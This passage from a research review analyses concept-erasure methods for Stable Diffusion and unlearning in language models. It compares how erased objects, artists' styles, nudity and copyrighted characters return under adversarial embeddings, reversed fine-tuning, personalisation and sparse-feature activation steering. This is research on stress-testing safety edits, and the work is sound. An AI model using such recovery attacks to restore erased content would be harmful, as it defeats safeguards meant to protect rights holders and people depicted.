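| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

On ordinary prompts, the methods perform almost equally. On the other tests, the results for UCE and both versions of ESD are consistent with avoidance, while gradient ascent comes closest to removal. The images produced in place of the erased concept also fit this division. As erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while ESD produced more varied images. A consistent substitute makes sense if the prompt still steers the model towards the concept and the model produces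 the closest likely alternative.

The three methods that best withstood the learned embeddings also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. They kept between 52 and 60 per cent accuracy on those concepts, while the other four kept between 70 and 75. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between accuracy on the target with learned embeddings and accuracy on unrelated concepts is 0.93. General damage doesn't fully explain the resistance, though. After gradient ascent, the model still drew unrelated concepts about half the time but the target at most 6.5 per cent of the time.

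RECE, STEREO and the task-vector method are hard to classify under either mechanism. RECE resisted adversarial prompts but often produced the erased concept when it completed a picture that the original model had begun. STEREO did so in 3.2 per cent of cases when it took over after five of the 50 steps, and in 21.2 per cent when it took over after ten. The task-vector method resisted learned embeddings but filled in a masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably. In one case, added noise brought back a church after both searches for a text input had failed. The published version of the study adds a test in which a classifier pushes the unfinished picture towards the concept, and this recovered traces even from models that had resisted the other tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

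That conclusion is probably right for UCE and ESD, because models erased with these methods produced the concept again from the original prompt when only extra noise was added. Some of the other tests supply part of the concept themselves. A picture begun by the original model may already contain the outline of a golf ball, and a learned embedding carries information from the pictures used to find it. A generator that had never seen a golf ball might also produce one in some of these tests, but the study includes no such generator for comparison. Such clues can matter a lot, as in the masked-picture test, where the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part left visible, and recognised the concept 62 to 69 per cent of the time for every method, including gradient ascent.

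The table is good evidence that the method matters, because only the method changed while the generator and the concepts stayed the same. The results combine objects and styles in one average, so they can't show whether the representation matters too.

### Return after light fine-tuning

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether a little more training would bring back an erased concept. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the models in two ways. Their ESD-Attack reverses the direction of ESD's training, while personalisation uses a few example pictures of the concept. For one object, a cassette player, each method took less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

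For objects, they measured how often a classifier recognised the concept, as a percentage:

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

For styles, they measured how closely CLIP matched the pictures to a description of the style:

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After personalisation |
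|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.219 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 0.666 |
| UCE | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.259 | 0.459 |

(The first two UCE averages follow from the scores for individual artists. The paper prints 0.245 and 0.115.)

Both objects and styles came back, but the two scales have nothing in common, so the tables can't show which came back more fully.

Liu and Zhang take the results as evidence that the erased models had kept most of their ability, but the personalisation figures are weak support for this. After ESD and personalisation, the score for Caravaggio was 0.971, compared with 0.226 in the original model. A model can't recover more than it had, so much of that score must come from the new pictures. Personalisation could also lower a score. After UCE, which had barely erased the golf ball, the classifier still recognised it 68.5 per cent of the time, and personalisation reduced this to 15.0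 per cent.

The reversed training is more informative, but it also has a problem. It trains the erased model to match a set of target predictions, and the paper's notation doesn't make clear whether those predictions come from the original model or the erased one. If they come from the original, the test measures how fast the erased model can copy the original rather than what it kept. Here too, the right comparison would have been a model that had never learned the concept.

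How fully an object returns may depend on both the erasure method and the concept. After ESD, reversed training brought every object back to within about three points of its original score, or above it. After UCE, the French horn returned almost completely (99.3 per cent, from 99.8 originally), while the tench, a fish, reached only 4.5 per cent, from 68.0. The tench's representation in the original model can't fully explain this low score, since the tench came back fully after ESD, and the method can't either, since the French horn also went through UCE. Liu and Zhang didn't measure how the generator represents either object.

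### An audit with sparse features

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the activations and left the weights and prompts alone. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked for features that responded to a concept in that model but much less after erasure. They then added the missing activity to the erased model, using the same fixed direction for every test prompt, and checked whether the concept appeared. As a control, they added equally strong activity along random features.

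The audit covered all 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasure methods. In 11 of these, erasure had failed so often that too few pictures remained to test. For the other 67, a concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and a statistical test confirmed the difference. The researchers ran each audit twice, once on the layers where the concept's effect was most consistent and once on those where it was largest relative to other activity.

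| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered, most consistent layers | Recovered, largest-effect layers | Recovered in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Artists' styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last column gives a favourable estimate because it uses the better of two results on the same test scenes, and Shi, Wei and colleagues call these results exploratory. When they rebuilt the audit for cats erased with UCE and fixed every setting before generating new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures and in none of the controls. That falls short of their own 20-point margin, although the detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 pictures from the original model. Human raters recognised a cat in 12 of a sample of 20 pictures, compared with 2 in the control. A trial on FLUX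 with a breed of dog gave 11 of 48, little different from 8 with random features and 6 with no intervention.

### Which explains more, the concept or the method?

Of the three image studies, only this audit covers several kinds of concept and reports a result for every combination of concept and method on a single criterion. In its results, the concept predicts recovery better than the method does. Eight of the 13 concepts had the same outcome under every method tested. Bicycles, trucks, nudity, *Star Wars* stormtroopers and the style of the painter Georges Seurat always came back, while the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner never did. Recovery rates ranged from 38 per cent (ESD-u) to 70 per cent (SDErasure) across methods, but from 26 to 100 per cent across kinds of concept.

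This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found large differences between methods, probably because the audit covered a narrower range of methods. Five of its six methods changed only cross-attention weights, and it left out gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO, the three that had resisted best. Lu and colleagues averaged over concepts, so they could not have seen differences between concepts.

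Differences between concepts in the audit also don't by themselves establish that the concepts are represented differently, because the audit used different detectors and thresholds for different concepts. On the test scenes, its Monet detector recognised only 47 per cent of the original model's own pictures, while its bicycle detector recognised all of them, so it was harder for a picture to count as a Monet than as a bicycle.

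A comparison within the study avoids this problem. Besides the sparse features, the researchers tested a dense direction, which is the average difference between activations with and without the concept, scaled to the same size. In the layers with the largest effect, the sparse direction brought objects back in 68 per cent of pictures and the dense one in 20 per cent. For styles the order reversed, with 24 per cent for the sparse direction and 37 per cent for the dense one. Differences in detector strictness can't explain this reversal, because the researchers used the same detector for both directions on each concept.

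The dense direction met the 20-point margin in 9 of the 14 combinations involving Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. The audit's sparse features had recovered none of the 14. This fits Lei and Yao's experience that searching for a few selective features tends to miss styles. The result is the best evidence in these studies that the type of representation affects what a test will find, but it is weaker evidence about what an erasure method removes. Learned embeddings, which draw on example pictures, brought back concepts, including Van Gogh and Kirchner, in 56 of the 67 combinations. The low recovery rate for styles therefore reflects the audit's tools at least as much as the thoroughness of the erasure.

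The direction also comes from the original model, so it carries information from that model. In an early version of the audit, the researchers added the cat direction while prompting an erased model for dogs. A cat detector fired on 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the direction, and the number still showing a dog fell from 32 to 20. The erased model could evidently still use that direction to draw a cat, but this doesn't show that it would have produced the direction on its own. The bias that restored a feature in Samanta and colleagues' small networks raises the same problem, because it was also saved from the original network.

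### Parts without the whole

In many of the audit's failures, only part of the erased concept returned. Attempts to restore cats produced fur that filled the frame, or an eye and a nose at the edge of a picture with no cat in it. Attempts to restore trucks produced box-shaped buildings and piles of pipes and wheels. Spider-Man's gloved hand returned in its web-shooting pose, but his suit was grey instead of red and blue. One erased model drew a white animal in place of Pikachu. The intervention added Pikachu's pointed ears, black eyes and cheek marks to the animal, but not the yellow coat.

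Styles came back as surface texture. Van Gogh's brushstrokes covered the image but the still life disappeared, sometimes leaving an almost uniform orange field that the detector still scored as close to a Van Gogh. Kirchner's black outlines and flat, saturated colours returned without his forms.

Some of the successes have the same weakness. On the largest-effect layers, the detector found a bicycle in every picture, but repeated bicycle frames had crowded out the person the prompt also asked for, who remained in only 1 per cent of the pictures. All five recoveries of a style were of Seurat, who painted in small dots, and what returned was mostly the dots. When the researchers gave the detector "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, its recognition of Seurat fell from 94 to 19 per cent after ESD-x and from 78 to 22 per cent after UCE. For the original model's pictures, recognition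 fell only from 88 to 75 per cent in one case and stayed at 89 per cent in the other.

The audit adds the same direction at every position in the picture and at every step, so it cannot specify that the ears go above the eyes. It would therefore tend to produce texture and fragments even if the erased model had kept the whole layout. Another possible explanation is that erasure destroys the arrangement of a concept and spares its parts, which would fit Xiahou and colleagues' suggestion that a church needs several features because it has several visual parts. Separating the two explanations would take an intervention that varies across the picture.

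### Erasures that revive earlier ones

A concept can also return without anyone trying to recover it. In UnlearnCanvas, later erasures sometimes revived styles that earlier ones had suppressed. A company that receives removal requests over several years would face this risk, and it would miss any revivals if it tested each concept only on the day it was erased.

One possible explanation is that concepts overlap. Suppose a first edit changes the output for "Van Gogh" by an amount d, and the vectors for "Van Gogh" and "Monet" have a cosine of 0.5. The edit then also moves Monet's output by 0.5d. If a second edit has to erase some other style while keeping Monet's output as it was in the original model, it must move that output back by 0.5d. Because the overlap works in both directions, this also moves Van Gogh's output back by 0.25d, which undoes a quarter of the first erasure.

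In this example, the revival happens only if the representations overlap and the method protects Monet without also maintaining the first erasure. Reapplying all earlier erasure requests with each new one would prevent it. The benchmark's finding is about styles and includes no measurements of their overlap, so it doesn't show how much of the revival this mechanism explains.

### Relearning and distance between weights

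In language models, the clearest differences in relearning have depended on where the edit was made. Guo and colleagues' edits to early lookup layers resisted retraining better than edits guided by causal tracing, and in LACUNA, changing only the weights that held people's email addresses resulted in the fewest leaked addresses. Other researchers have studied the weights as a whole. If an erased model's weights remain close to the original ones, a little training in almost any direction that helps the old task may move them back.

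*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025; cited in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of unlearning) aims to make unlearning resistant to tampering by regularising in weight space, which means adding a loss term that depends on the weights themselves. One example is weight divergence regularisation.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends the network's current weights with randomly initialised ones. If the current weights made up 90 per cent of each blend, the original values' share would fall to about 12 per cent after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The blending is meant to raise the network's condition number, which tends to be high before training and to fall during it. When the condition number is high, the network responds very unevenly to changes in different directions, and training by gradient descent is slow. Blending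 alone would gradually erase everything the network had learned, so the method has to balance it against other terms during unlearning.

Both proposals attribute durability to the erasure method, since neither the blending nor a penalty on overall distance depends on how many directions a concept occupies or what it shares with other concepts. The image results give mixed support to the idea that moving the weights farther makes erasure last. UCE deliberately makes the smallest change that meets its objective, and in Lu and colleagues' tests the concepts it erased were the easiest to bring back with a learned embedding. But when Liu and Zhang reversed ESD's training, objects returned more fully after ESD than after UCE, perhaps because that kind of retraining undoes ESD's change most directly. LACUNA complicates the idea further, since its most leak-resistant edit for email addresses changed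 only a small share of the weights. How far the weights move may matter less than whether they move away from the values that held the concept.

Shilov and colleagues' masked model comes closest to durable removal, but masking both kept the knowledge separate and made it possible to delete whole weights, so the durability can't be attributed to the representation alone. To test directly whether a less entangled concept takes more retraining to recover, one could retrain Wybitul and colleagues' six models on biology after unlearning and measure how much text each one needs.
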